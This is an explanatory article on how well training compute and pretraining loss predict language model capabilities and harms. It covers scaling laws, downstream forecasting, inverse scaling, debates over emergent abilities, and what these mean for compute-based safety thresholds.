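# How well training compute predicts new AI abilities and harms, and what that means for forecasts and safety rules

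## Training compute and the argument that links it to harm

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. Totals for large models are so big that they are written as powers of ten, such as 10^26 FLOP, which is a one followed by 26 zeros. Since 2023, regulators in the United States and the European Union have set thresholds based on training compute, and forecasters extrapolate it to guess what future models will be able to do. Both practices treat the amount of arithmetic used in training as evidence of how a model will behave. The reasons for this start with how developers make language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding agents.

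### How a language model is made

A language model is a long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a fixed set of calculations that use them. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next.

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer runs text through the model, which assigns probabilities to the next token at each position. The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next token, then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the correct token more likely. After trillions of tokens, the model has learned grammar, facts, some arithmetic and a good deal of programming without anyone coding them in, because they all help it predict text. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes the process as training a compressor, since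 a program that predicts text well can also store it in less space. Pachocki thinks most other techniques in modern AI make use of the intelligence that pretraining produces.

A freshly pretrained model only continues text and does not yet follow instructions or behave like an assistant (Llama Team at Meta, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers. Many also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Meta kept this stage simple for Llama 3 and avoided more elaborate reinforcement learning algorithms, which it considered less stable and harder to scale. By contrast, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* describes pretraining and reasoning training as two separate things to scale up. In reasoning training,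 a model learns to produce a chain of thought before it answers. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, credits the reinforcement learning stage with teaching models to solve science problems and write code, among other things.

After training, the model's parameters stay fixed while people use it. Engineers call this stage inference, and it requires new computation for every token the model reads or writes. A model that reasons at length before answering can use a great deal of inference compute, which training compute figures don't include.

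### Counting the operations

The usual way to estimate training compute comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, an earlier paper that Jared Kaplan co-led:

C ≈ 6ND

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. To make a prediction, the model multiplies each parameter by some number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter per token. Working out how each parameter should change takes about twice as many operations, bringing the total to six.

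Llama 3.1 405B, the largest of Meta's Llama 3 models, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta pretrained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule gives

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is the figure Meta itself reports. For a sense of what that means in hardware, Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. Meta's run would have occupied some 200,000 of them for that week. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, took 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP by the count in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), less than a hundredth as much. The first model above 10^26 FLOP in the database behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) is xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, and that figure is an outside estimate.

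The rule is a good approximation for pretraining. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) counted the operations in detail for six model sizes, and their totals were within about 10 percent of the rule's estimates. In a "mixture of experts" model, each token passes through only part of the network, so *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, counts only the active parameters as N.

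6ND also omits everything after pretraining, which is a larger gap. Heim and Koessler put the compute for fine-tuning (further training of a pretrained model) at around 1 percent of the pretraining total in the usual case and about 14 percent in the largest case they knew of. Those figures date from 2024, and even a small share of compute may have a large effect. Heim and Koessler also cite estimates that improvements made after pretraining can help as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute.

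### From compute to prediction error

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Each token's score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it as the next token, and the loss is the average of these scores. The score is 0.69 for a probability of one half, 2.30 for one in ten, and zero for a probability of one. Some researchers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of seven means that the model's uncertainty is, on average, equal to that of a choice among seven equally likely tokens.

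Kaplan and colleagues trained many small models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, and found that loss fell along smooth curves as they added parameters, data or compute. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The curves were power laws, which means that multiplying an input by a given factor always cuts the loss by the same proportion. Doubling the number of parameters, for instance, cut the loss by about 5%. Fitted formulas of this kind are called scaling laws. The paper also recommended that developers with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Developers built very large models in line with this advice, and for a while trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens regardless of size.

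Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, thought the advice was wrong. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted the final loss L with

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. E is a floor. Text is partly unpredictable, and even an ideal predictor would make errors at this rate. A/N^a is the penalty for having a finite model, and B/D^b the penalty for training on a finite amount of text. Their conclusion was that model and data should grow in roughly equal proportion. To test it they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute budget as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. The formula gives a loss of about 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla did predict text better, and it beat Gopher on the great majority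 of the tasks they tried.

In the same formula, E is constant, so extra compute can reduce only the other two terms, which together make up the reducible loss. For a given amount of compute, 6ND, the best N and D are those that minimize the sum of these terms. With the published exponents, the best way to use ten times as much compute is to make the model about 2.8 times larger and train it on about 3.5 times as much text. The model term then falls by a factor of 2.8^0.34 and the data term by a factor of 3.5^0.28, both about 1.42, so the reducible loss falls by roughly 30 percent. More generally, the reducible loss is proportional to C^(−ab/(a+b)), a result that Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) also derive in *Small-Scale Experiments*. With these constants the exponent is about −0.154, so a hundredfold increase in compute roughly halves the reducible loss.

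Scaling Chinchilla up tenfold in this way would lower its predicted total loss by only 4 percent, from 1.94 to 1.86. The improvement also depends heavily on how the extra compute is spent. If all of it went into a bigger Chinchilla, with no extra text, the reducible loss would fall by only 18 percent.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a chart in Hoffmann's paper, refitted the formula and got constants noticeably different from the published ones. The original fitting procedure had stopped too early, as Hoffmann's team later confirmed, and rounding the exponents had made the fit worse still. The corrected exponents, 0.3478 and 0.3658, put the benefit of a tenfold increase at about 34 percent, so the size of the effect is roughly unchanged. The original fit also implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla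 had used 20, and the corrected fit removes this discrepancy.

Twenty tokens per parameter has since become a rule of thumb, and developers break it on purpose. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the ratio is optimal only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed amount of training compute. A company that expects millions of users may prefer to train a small model for far longer, because a small model is cheap to run. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, had about 4,500 tokens per parameter and used roughly three times Chinchilla's compute. Hoffmann's published constants nevertheless predict almost the same loss for both models, and the corrected constants predict a higher loss for Qwen3-8B. These predictions stretch the formula far beyond the data behind it, and the real models learned from different text. Training compute limits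 how low a loss a developer could have reached, but the developer may have had a different goal, such as a model that is cheap to run.

All of these relations hold for a fixed recipe (one architecture, one training method and one kind of data), and their constants change when the recipe changes. Kaplan and colleagues warned that their constants depended on the vocabulary and on how they split text into tokens, and so had no fundamental meaning. The recipe also has to be well tuned. Lourie and colleagues, working with models of 4 to 34 million parameters, found no visible scaling law when they tried only four combinations of training settings at each size, but found an accurate one when they tried 256.

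Companies have begun to publish loss figures for their models. In November 2026, OpenAI released the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, reports that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did between 2022 and 2025. The curve reflects both growth in compute and changes in the training recipe, so nobody can derive a scaling law directly from it. Comparing it with another company's curve also requires care, because different tokenizers and datasets produce different scores, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

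### The argument in four premises

Most people outside the laboratories care about capability and harm, not prediction error for its own sake. Capability is what a model can do when someone makes a serious attempt to get it to. Harm is damage to people, property or institutions that follows from what the model does or helps someone to do. Researchers usually measure capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, a well-known benchmark, has exam-like questions in 57 subjects. Guessing earns 25 percent, and human experts average about 90 percent.

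| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (6ND) | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 | 43.9% |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 67.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 87.3% |

The case for treating compute as a warning of harm, in its full-strength form, runs as follows.

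1. More training compute lowers a model's loss.
2. Lower loss brings particular abilities, and brings them at predictable points.
3. Compute ranks models by capability, across developers and across years.
4. More capability means more harm.

Therefore a figure for training compute can tell a government, in advance, which models need safety requirements.

The claim about loss has the best support, provided the training recipe is fixed and the compute is used efficiently. Developers rely on it when deciding how to spend their own money. Meta, for example, trained small models on different mixtures of data and used the results to predict how well a large model would perform if trained on each mixture.

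Predicting particular abilities from loss is harder. Loss is an average over all the test text, most of it mundane, and the formula does not show which skills depend on the next 4 percent reduction. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher but did worse on four of the 57 MMLU subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic. Lourie and colleagues rely on a finding that models with equal loss have equal capabilities as long as the pretraining data stays the same, but they add that this can hold even when nobody knows in advance what those capabilities will be. When OpenAI published its curve, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would arrive at which level of loss.

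A law also needs a given amount of compute to indicate about the same capability for every developer, because it sets one threshold for all of them and keeps it for years. The table gives some reason to doubt that it does. From GPT-3 to Chinchilla, compute less than doubled, but the score rose by 24 points. The next 20 points came with about 65 times more compute, though scores this near the top of a test have less room to rise. In general, the compute needed for a given level of capability falls as methods improve. Ranking models by compute could still be roughly right even if the timing of particular abilities is unpredictable. Epoch AI calls compute a useful proxy for capability because it is linked to benchmark performance, an argument that doesn't depend on loss. A government could use such a ranking to decide which models to examine first, but not to predict what it would find.

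Heim and Koessler give several reasons to expect the potential for harm to grow with capability. Many abilities are dual-use. For example, a model that finds software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders. A more capable model could also do more damage if it pursued aims its developer did not intend. And people use capable models more widely and rely on them more heavily, so failures have more serious consequences. Some harms may not grow with capability, however. Hoffmann and colleagues compared 25,000 unprompted text samples from Chinchilla with samples from Gopher and found practically no difference in toxicity, despite Chinchilla's lower loss.

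### Why a signal in advance is attractive

A developer chooses N and D before a training run begins, so anyone who knows the plan can estimate the compute in advance with simple arithmetic. But testers can measure capabilities only once there is a model to test. By then the developer has spent the money and holds a file of parameters that someone could steal, publish or use inside the company. Some precautions, such as securing the computers that will store those parameters, are most useful if they are in place before the model exists.

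Heim and Koessler list further reasons to base rules on training compute. Compute is easy to measure, and the companies that rent out computing power can confirm a developer's figure without learning its trade secrets. Cutting compute to stay under a limit generally produces a weaker model, which makes evasion partly self-defeating. And because using more compute costs more, a high limit spares small developers and applies to those best able to pay for compliance.

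They consider compute a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk, but good enough to serve as an initial filter. In their view, crossing the limit should lead to notification and closer study, and the results, above all those of capability tests, should determine which safeguards a model needs. Such a filter depends much less on the four premises. If it catches a harmless model, it leads only to some paperwork and a round of testing, whereas a rule that imposed expensive safeguards based on compute alone would have to be right far more often.

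## Whether lower loss predicts performance on particular tasks

The second premise is that lower loss brings particular abilities at predictable points. OpenAI tested part of this with GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts made from much smaller models trained the same way. Shortly after the main run began, engineers fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The fitted curve closely predicted the finished model's loss on OpenAI's own code.

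The other forecast concerned HumanEval, a benchmark in which models write short Python functions. The forecasters used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and worked with the pass rate, which is the share of attempts that solve a problem:

−average of log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

Here C is compute, and α and k are constants fitted to the small models. On a logarithmic scale, going from one success in a thousand attempts to one in a hundred counts as much as going from one in ten to certain success. Progress is therefore visible long before a model is useful for the task. Because the logarithm of zero is undefined, OpenAI kept only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast for the third-easiest group, which OpenAI shows in a chart, was very accurate. The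 other forecasts were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

In the same report, OpenAI gives the Hindsight Neglect task as an example of a capability that is still hard to predict. In this task, a model reads about a bet and judges whether it was worth taking. Someone who stakes $100 on a 5 percent chance of winning $200 has made a bad bet, even if they happen to win. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that the model first sees worked examples in which every good bet wins and every bad bet loses, and then gets a question in which a good bet loses or a bad bet wins. Accuracy had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the smaller models would have badly underestimated its accuracy.

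### Fitting a curve from loss to task scores

Downstream tasks are tasks that people care about for their own sake, such as coding or answering exam questions. A downstream scaling law is a formula that predicts scores on them. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) describe how to build one in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*. They trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three public text collections, C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb.

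The recipe starts with an ordinary scaling law, fitted to small models, that gives loss as a function of compute and of the number of training tokens per parameter. The same kind of small models then attempt the downstream tasks, and the researchers fit a curve from loss to task results:

y = a × exp(cx) + b

In this formula x is the loss and y is the share of questions the model gets wrong. The constants a and c are negative, and b is the error rate that a very poor model approaches. Combining the two formulas forecasts the error rate for a planned training run. Equal cuts in loss bring growing reductions in the error rate. With the invented values a = −3, c = −1 and b = 0.75, cutting the loss from 3.0 to 2.5 lowers the error rate from 60 to 50 percent, and cutting it again to 2.0 lowers the error rate to 34 percent. Researchers call such a law linear because y plotted against exp(cx) is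 a straight line.

Gadre and colleagues fitted the curve to models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, then forecast the results of a 6.9-billion-parameter model that took about 20 times as much compute as all the fitted models together. The table shows how far off each forecast was, as a percentage of the true error rate.

| Training data | Average of 17 tasks | ARC-Easy | OpenBook QA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag |
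|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 28.96% | 16.80% | 15.01% | 79.58% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5.21% | 8.44% | 14.39% | 25.73% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.94% | 26.06% | 1.92% | 16.55% | 81.96% |

Forecasts of average performance across tasks are very accurate, but forecasts for single tasks are mostly poor. In HellaSwag, for example, a model must choose the most sensible ending to an everyday scene. If it actually got 30 percent of the questions wrong, a relative error of 80 percent would mean a forecast of either 54 or 6 percent. Even the accuracy of the average forecasts depended on including a fairly large model in the fit. Leaving out the 1.4-billion-parameter model raised the relative error for RedPajama from 0.05 to 10.64 percent.

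### The 46 tasks

Gadre and colleagues chose the 17 tasks in the average from a set of 46, keeping those on which at least one model of 154 million parameters beat random guessing by ten percentage points. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined all 46 and found that only 18 (39 percent) improved smoothly enough to fit a linear law.

They sorted the other 28 tasks into five groups by type of failure. Scores on inverse tasks got worse as the loss fell, and scores on nonmonotonic tasks changed direction. Scores on noisy tasks improved but were so scattered that a fitted line was of little use. Scores on trendless tasks showed no relation to loss. Scores on breakthrough tasks stayed flat and then climbed steeply, in an S-shape that is hard to extrapolate from its early part.

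The 46 tasks include 29 that Gadre's team had set aside because small models could barely do them, so some of the irregular results may come from models that were too small for the tasks. This is a fair point in defense of downstream scaling laws, but it doesn't help governments much, because the abilities they most want to foresee are ones that small models lack.

Lourie and colleagues also found that the results depend on the validation text, the shared text on which researchers measure the loss of models trained on different data. With C4 as the validation text, models trained on C4 and on RedPajama followed the same curve on HellaSwag. With a collection of code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models appeared far better for a given loss. On CoQA, a test of conversational questions about a passage, the RedPajama models looked better when C4 was the validation text, but the C4 models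 looked better when the code was. A likely reason is that RedPajama contains a good deal of programming code and C4 very little. A model trained on C4 has to be much stronger overall to match a RedPajama model's loss on code, so at equal loss on code it looks better on other tasks.

Changing the way a test is run can have a similar effect. Ten of the tasks also appear in *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a separate set of experiments. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in Gadre's results but followed a clean scaling law in Magnusson's, where the questions had more answer choices. MMLU scores rose in both, with different shapes and amounts of noise. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend across Gadre's wider range of losses but none in Magnusson's models, whose losses covered too narrow a range. Lourie's team dropped another task, SocialIQA, from the analysis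 because the software used for Gadre's tests had errors in its answer key.

The 39 percent figure comes from one collection of models and a set of mostly academic tests, so it is not a general rate of predictability. Lourie's team also relied on existing results from two projects, which may share unknown biases. The largest model took about 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP by the 6ND rule, roughly 17,000 times less than 10^26. Lourie and colleagues limit their claim to current practice, noting that neural networks were once notoriously hard to train and that training them became routine as people learned how. The study does show that a forecaster has to check each task before relying on a curve for it.

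### Trends that reverse

Hindsight Neglect came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. Another of the eleven winning tasks, Redefine, includes questions such as what the first digit of "998+109" is if the expression is treated as text and no calculation is allowed. The answer is 9, but a model that can add may answer 1, because the sum is 1,107. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that when a wrong answer is the more probable continuation of the text, a better text predictor chooses it more consistently.

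Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the eleven tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. Performance still fell steadily with scale on only four tasks. It rose throughout on one, and on the other six, including Hindsight Neglect, it fell up to a certain model size and then rose. They guess that each task contains a distractor task, like the addition in Redefine, and that small models can do neither task and score near chance, medium-sized models do the distractor task instead of the intended one, and large models learn to ignore the distractor. They didn't test this explanation. On many of the U-shaped tasks, the largest model still did no better than the smallest. Adding a single solved example to the prompt turned the four remaining downward trends flat or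 U-shaped, so the direction of a trend can depend on how the question is asked.

An ordinary power law can't describe any of this, because it only ever moves in one direction. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a more flexible formula made of several power laws joined at "breaks". With one break it is

y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

where x is the quantity being scaled, such as compute, and y is the measure of performance. The break is at d, f sets how gradual it is, and c₁ is the change in slope. Far above d, the part of y that depends on x varies as x^(−c₀−c₁), so a suitable c₁ makes the curve turn around. Of the five formulas they compared, this one gave the best extrapolations on 75 percent of language tasks, and none of the others was best on more than 10 percent.

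The formula also shows why breaks are hard to foresee. When compute is far below d, the long bracket is almost exactly 1 and the formula reduces to a simple power law. With f = 0.2 and compute at a tenth of d, the bracket is 1.00001. Measurements in that range therefore give almost no information about where the break is or what happens after it. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) treats forecasts from such formulas as inherently uncertain and criticizes the usual practice of reporting a single best-fitting curve. To foresee a break, a forecaster needs another measurement that starts to change before the score does. Researchers separately dispute whether a sudden jump in the score reflects a real change in the model or is a product of the scoring rule.

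### Better predictors than loss alone

Loss tracks performance closely when models are trained on the same data. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), plotting each one's loss on general text against its loss on the correct answers to nine benchmarks. Changing the model's size or architecture barely moved the curve, and changing the tokenizer usually made only a small difference, but changing the training data moved it substantially. This is the evidence for the rule used by Lourie and colleagues in *Small-Scale Experiments* that models trained on the same data have about equal capability if their loss is equal. The rule is less useful for comparing different companies' models, because companies train on different data and often keep the details secret.

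A model's loss on the correct answer can also improve without raising its test score. One of the models in that study never beat guessing on a set of hard science questions, though its loss on them followed the curve. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes the difficulty of predicting multiple-choice scores to the probability that models give to the wrong answers. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 10 to 20 percent, and that of the most likely wrong answer from 5 to 25 percent. Its loss on the right answer falls from 2.30 to 1.61, but it now gets the question wrong.

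Developers often need only to rank their options, which is easier than predicting scores. Magnusson and colleagues trained 1,050 models on 25 text collections, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, to test whether small models could show which collections would produce better large ones. Models with 150 million parameters, each trained with roughly 2 percent of the compute of the largest, correctly predicted the better of two collections about 80 percent of the time, while guessing would be right half the time. Eight ways of fitting scaling laws to several sizes did no better for the same compute. Accuracy varied greatly by task. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, small models trained with 100,000 times less compute than the large ones could still predict the ranking, but on BoolQ almost nothing less than the full training run worked. Rankings on two coding benchmarks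 became about 80 percent predictable when the researchers used the probability the small models assigned to correct solutions instead of their scores, but this change didn't help on two mathematics benchmarks.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, take that idea further. They run an expert's written solution through a model and record how well the model predicts each step, giving more weight to some words, such as rare ones. They then combine these measurements into proxies for test performance. When they used the proxies to rank 18 models from six families on hard reasoning tests, the rankings had a correlation of 0.81 with the true order, where 1 is a perfect match. Rankings by loss on web text had a correlation of 0.36. They also forecast the final scores of OLMo-3-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, from the first 6 percent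 of its training. The typical error was 2.4 percentage points with a proxy, 5.9 with loss and 5.5 with compute. But the proxy forecasts were the most accurate on only five of the ten tests, and on ARC-Easy the proxy forecast was off by 4.9 points while the forecast from loss was almost perfect. OLMo-3-7B was the only model whose later scores they forecast from early training.

The most impressive predictions come from *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024), which used existing models instead of training new ones. Across 77 public models and eight standard benchmarks, three weighted combinations of the scores accounted for about 97 percent of the variation. The first, roughly a measure of general ability, accounted for nearly 80 percent. The researchers then fitted S-shaped curves relating these combinations to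 performance on harder tasks, using weaker models to predict how stronger ones would do. The predictions were accurate for word unscrambling and three-digit subtraction, on which large models had seemed to improve without warning. The curves also predicted GPT-4's results on two tests of AI agents from models that did much worse. The team published its formulas in May 2024, and they remained accurate for models released between then and September, including Llama 3.1 405B.

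Ruan and colleagues could predict stronger models' abilities on these tasks from other test scores. Their forecasts were much worse when they used training compute instead, probably because different model families get different amounts of ability from the same compute. Within a single family, general ability rose steadily with the logarithm of compute, so a developer with several earlier models of the same kind could use compute to forecast the next one. A regulator who knows only the planned FLOP of an unfamiliar model has no test scores to base a forecast on.

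### Averages and single tasks

Averages are easier to predict partly because errors cancel out. If forecasts for 17 tasks each miss by about 8 points, and the errors are independent, the forecast for their average will typically miss by about 2. Averaging also hides sudden changes. A 50-point jump on one of the 17 tasks raises the average by only about 3 points, which is easy to mistake for ordinary progress.

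A developer choosing between training recipes may care most about average performance. Safety rules usually concern specific abilities, such as breaking into a computer network or helping someone make a pathogen. A good forecast of general ability doesn't show whether a model will have those abilities, and the evidence for predicting single tasks comes mainly from tasks that weaker models can already do a little. OpenAI excluded problems its small models never solved, Gadre's team excluded tasks on which small models were close to guessing, and the curves from Ruan's team relied on models that did at least slightly better than chance.

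Proxy metrics might extend forecasts to harder tasks, because a model that always fails can still differ from earlier models in how well it predicts an expert's solution. Patel and colleagues haven't yet tried this on tasks that require a model to act over many steps, such as breaking into a network.

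## What emergence means and whether sudden jumps are real

The second premise includes the claim that abilities arrive at predictable points as loss falls. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gave an early reason to doubt this. Loss falls smoothly as models grow, but a single skill can appear abruptly. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters solved three-digit additions less than 1 percent of the time. The 13-billion-parameter model solved them 8 percent of the time, and the 175-billion-parameter model 80 percent. The paper compares predicting a single skill to predicting one day's weather, which is harder than predicting a season's.

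Four months later, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, written mainly by researchers at Google, defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Most later work uses this definition. On a chart of scores against training compute, an emergent ability stays close to random guessing up to some point and then rises well above it. The paper lists more than 20 examples and the amount of compute at which each one appeared. These amounts range from about 9 × 10^19 FLOP, for eight-digit addition with written-out working, to 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, for a test of word meaning called Word in Context.

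Word in Context is also an example of how experts can easily misread a flat trend. GPT-3 did no better than guessing on it, and its developers suggested that the architecture or training objective might be the cause and proposed trying a different design. Google's PaLM, trained with about eight times as much compute, later beat guessing without any such redesign.

According to the same paper, these thresholds can differ between models. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than chance on 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests. GPT-3 did not, although it is much larger and was trained with slightly more compute. Better training data may explain PaLM's advantage.

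### Four meanings of "emergent"

The 2022 definition treats emergent abilities as unpredictable because smaller models lack them, but that doesn't follow. A score of zero only prevents researchers from extrapolating that score, and some other measurement may have been improving all along. Many writers also take emergence to mean a sudden change. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) points out that others use the word for any ability that nobody explicitly trained the model to have, such as legal reasoning.

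"Emergent" can therefore mean absent in small models and present in large ones, sudden, unpredictable from smaller models, or never explicitly trained for. An ability can have one of these properties without another:

- **Absent, then present, without a jump.** In experiments by Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, models guessed at random on MMLU until their loss fell to about 2.2. After that, their scores climbed gradually.
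- **Sudden but predictable.** Three-digit subtraction seemed to jump as models grew, but Ruan and colleagues forecast it from weaker models' results on other tests.
- **Unpredictable but not sudden.** HellaSwag scores rose steadily from the start in Du's experiments, but forecasts by Gadre's team missed the error rate by as much as 82 percent.
- **Never trained for, but smooth.** Ganguli and colleagues found that language models could work as simple recommendation systems with almost no training for the job, and that they did it better as they grew.

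The eight-digit addition in the 2022 list is an example of the opposite kind. Researchers fine-tuned the models to write out their working, but doing so helped only models with at least 40 million parameters.

Krakauer and colleagues, who study complex systems, think none of these grounds is enough to call a language model's ability emergent without evidence of a simplification inside the network. Engineers use such a simplification when they describe a moving fluid by its pressure and mass without tracking each molecule, and it involves no abrupt change. The philosopher Vladimír Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, considers the abilities genuinely emergent because they come from many simple parts working together, and thinks debates about metrics miss this. Even if one of these views is right, it may not help a forecaster, who needs to know when an ability will arrive.

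### How a scoring rule can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many published jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a test gives credit for a five-token answer, such as the digits of a sum, only if all five tokens are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it passes with probability p^5.

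| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all five are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 2.5 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 1.0 | 33% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.5 | 59% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 77% |

If a model got each token right 20 percent of the time, its chance of a perfect answer would be 0.03 percent, which would show up as zero on most tests. Exact-match scores would stay near zero and then climb steeply, even though the number of wrong tokens fell steadily throughout.

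Schaeffer's team builds this into a scaling law. If loss per token falls as a power of the number of parameters N, then for answers of m tokens

accuracy ≈ exp(−(N/c)^α)^m

where c is a positive constant and α is negative. The formula has no break in it anywhere, but for long answers its graph looks much like the published examples of emergence. The independence assumption is false, as the team admits, since one wrong digit often leads to another.

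A small test can also miss a low success rate. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has a 90 percent chance of scoring zero on a test with 100 questions.

To check the argument, the team gave models from the GPT-3 family two-digit multiplications and four-digit additions. Exact-match scores jumped for the longer answers. When they rescored the same answers by the number of edits needed to correct them, the improvement was smooth. They also generated more test questions, and with these even the smallest model scored above chance.

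"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined earlier claims of emergence in BIG-Bench. More than 92 percent of the cases in a hand-compiled list relied on one of two all-or-nothing metrics. Exact string match gives credit only for a perfect answer, and multiple-choice grade gives full credit if the right option has the highest probability and none otherwise. The researchers rescored some of the multiple-choice results of Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between a model's probabilities and the correct answer, and the jumps disappeared. They also created an apparent jump in small image models, which got steadily better at reconstructing pictures but seemed to gain the ability all at once when the researchers counted only pictures with an error below a chosen cutoff.

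The 92 percent figure describes which metrics the claims relied on. It does not mean that the metric caused 92 percent of the jumps. The team rescored only a few tasks, and could not test several models with claimed emergent abilities because their developers kept them private. The paper says that language models may still have emergent abilities. Schaeffer was less cautious in an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, saying that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric.

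A harsh metric can also be the right one. A phone number with one wrong digit won't reach the right person, and a program with one wrong character may not run. For tasks like these, a model's usefulness really does jump, even if nothing inside the model changes abruptly. But a forecaster who measured accuracy token by token would have some chance of predicting the jump.

### Thresholds that survive gentler scoring

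Du's team, at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, tested whether emergence disappears under continuous metrics. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on English and Chinese text, saved copies about every 43 billion tokens, and tried each copy on 12 sets of questions. On eight sets, scores improved from the start. The other four were two exam benchmarks (MMLU and a Chinese one) and math word problems in each language. On those four, models of all three sizes stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. The turning point remained when the researchers scored the two exam benchmarks by the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy.

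The Brier score complicates this, because it improved even before the threshold. Du and colleagues explain why with two models that give the same answer whatever the question. Each question has four options, which are correct equally often. A model that always chooses A with complete confidence gets an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. One that always gives each option 25 percent gets 0.75. A drop from 1.5 to 0.75 therefore shows only that a model has stopped being overconfident. By Du and colleagues' reading, only the largest model in Schaeffer's rescored LaMDA results did better than chance, although they had to guess how Schaeffer's team had scaled the scores.

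These results support a threshold but not a sudden jump, because scores rose gradually once loss fell below 2.2. That figure applies only to the team's own tokenizer and training text, since loss values depend on both.

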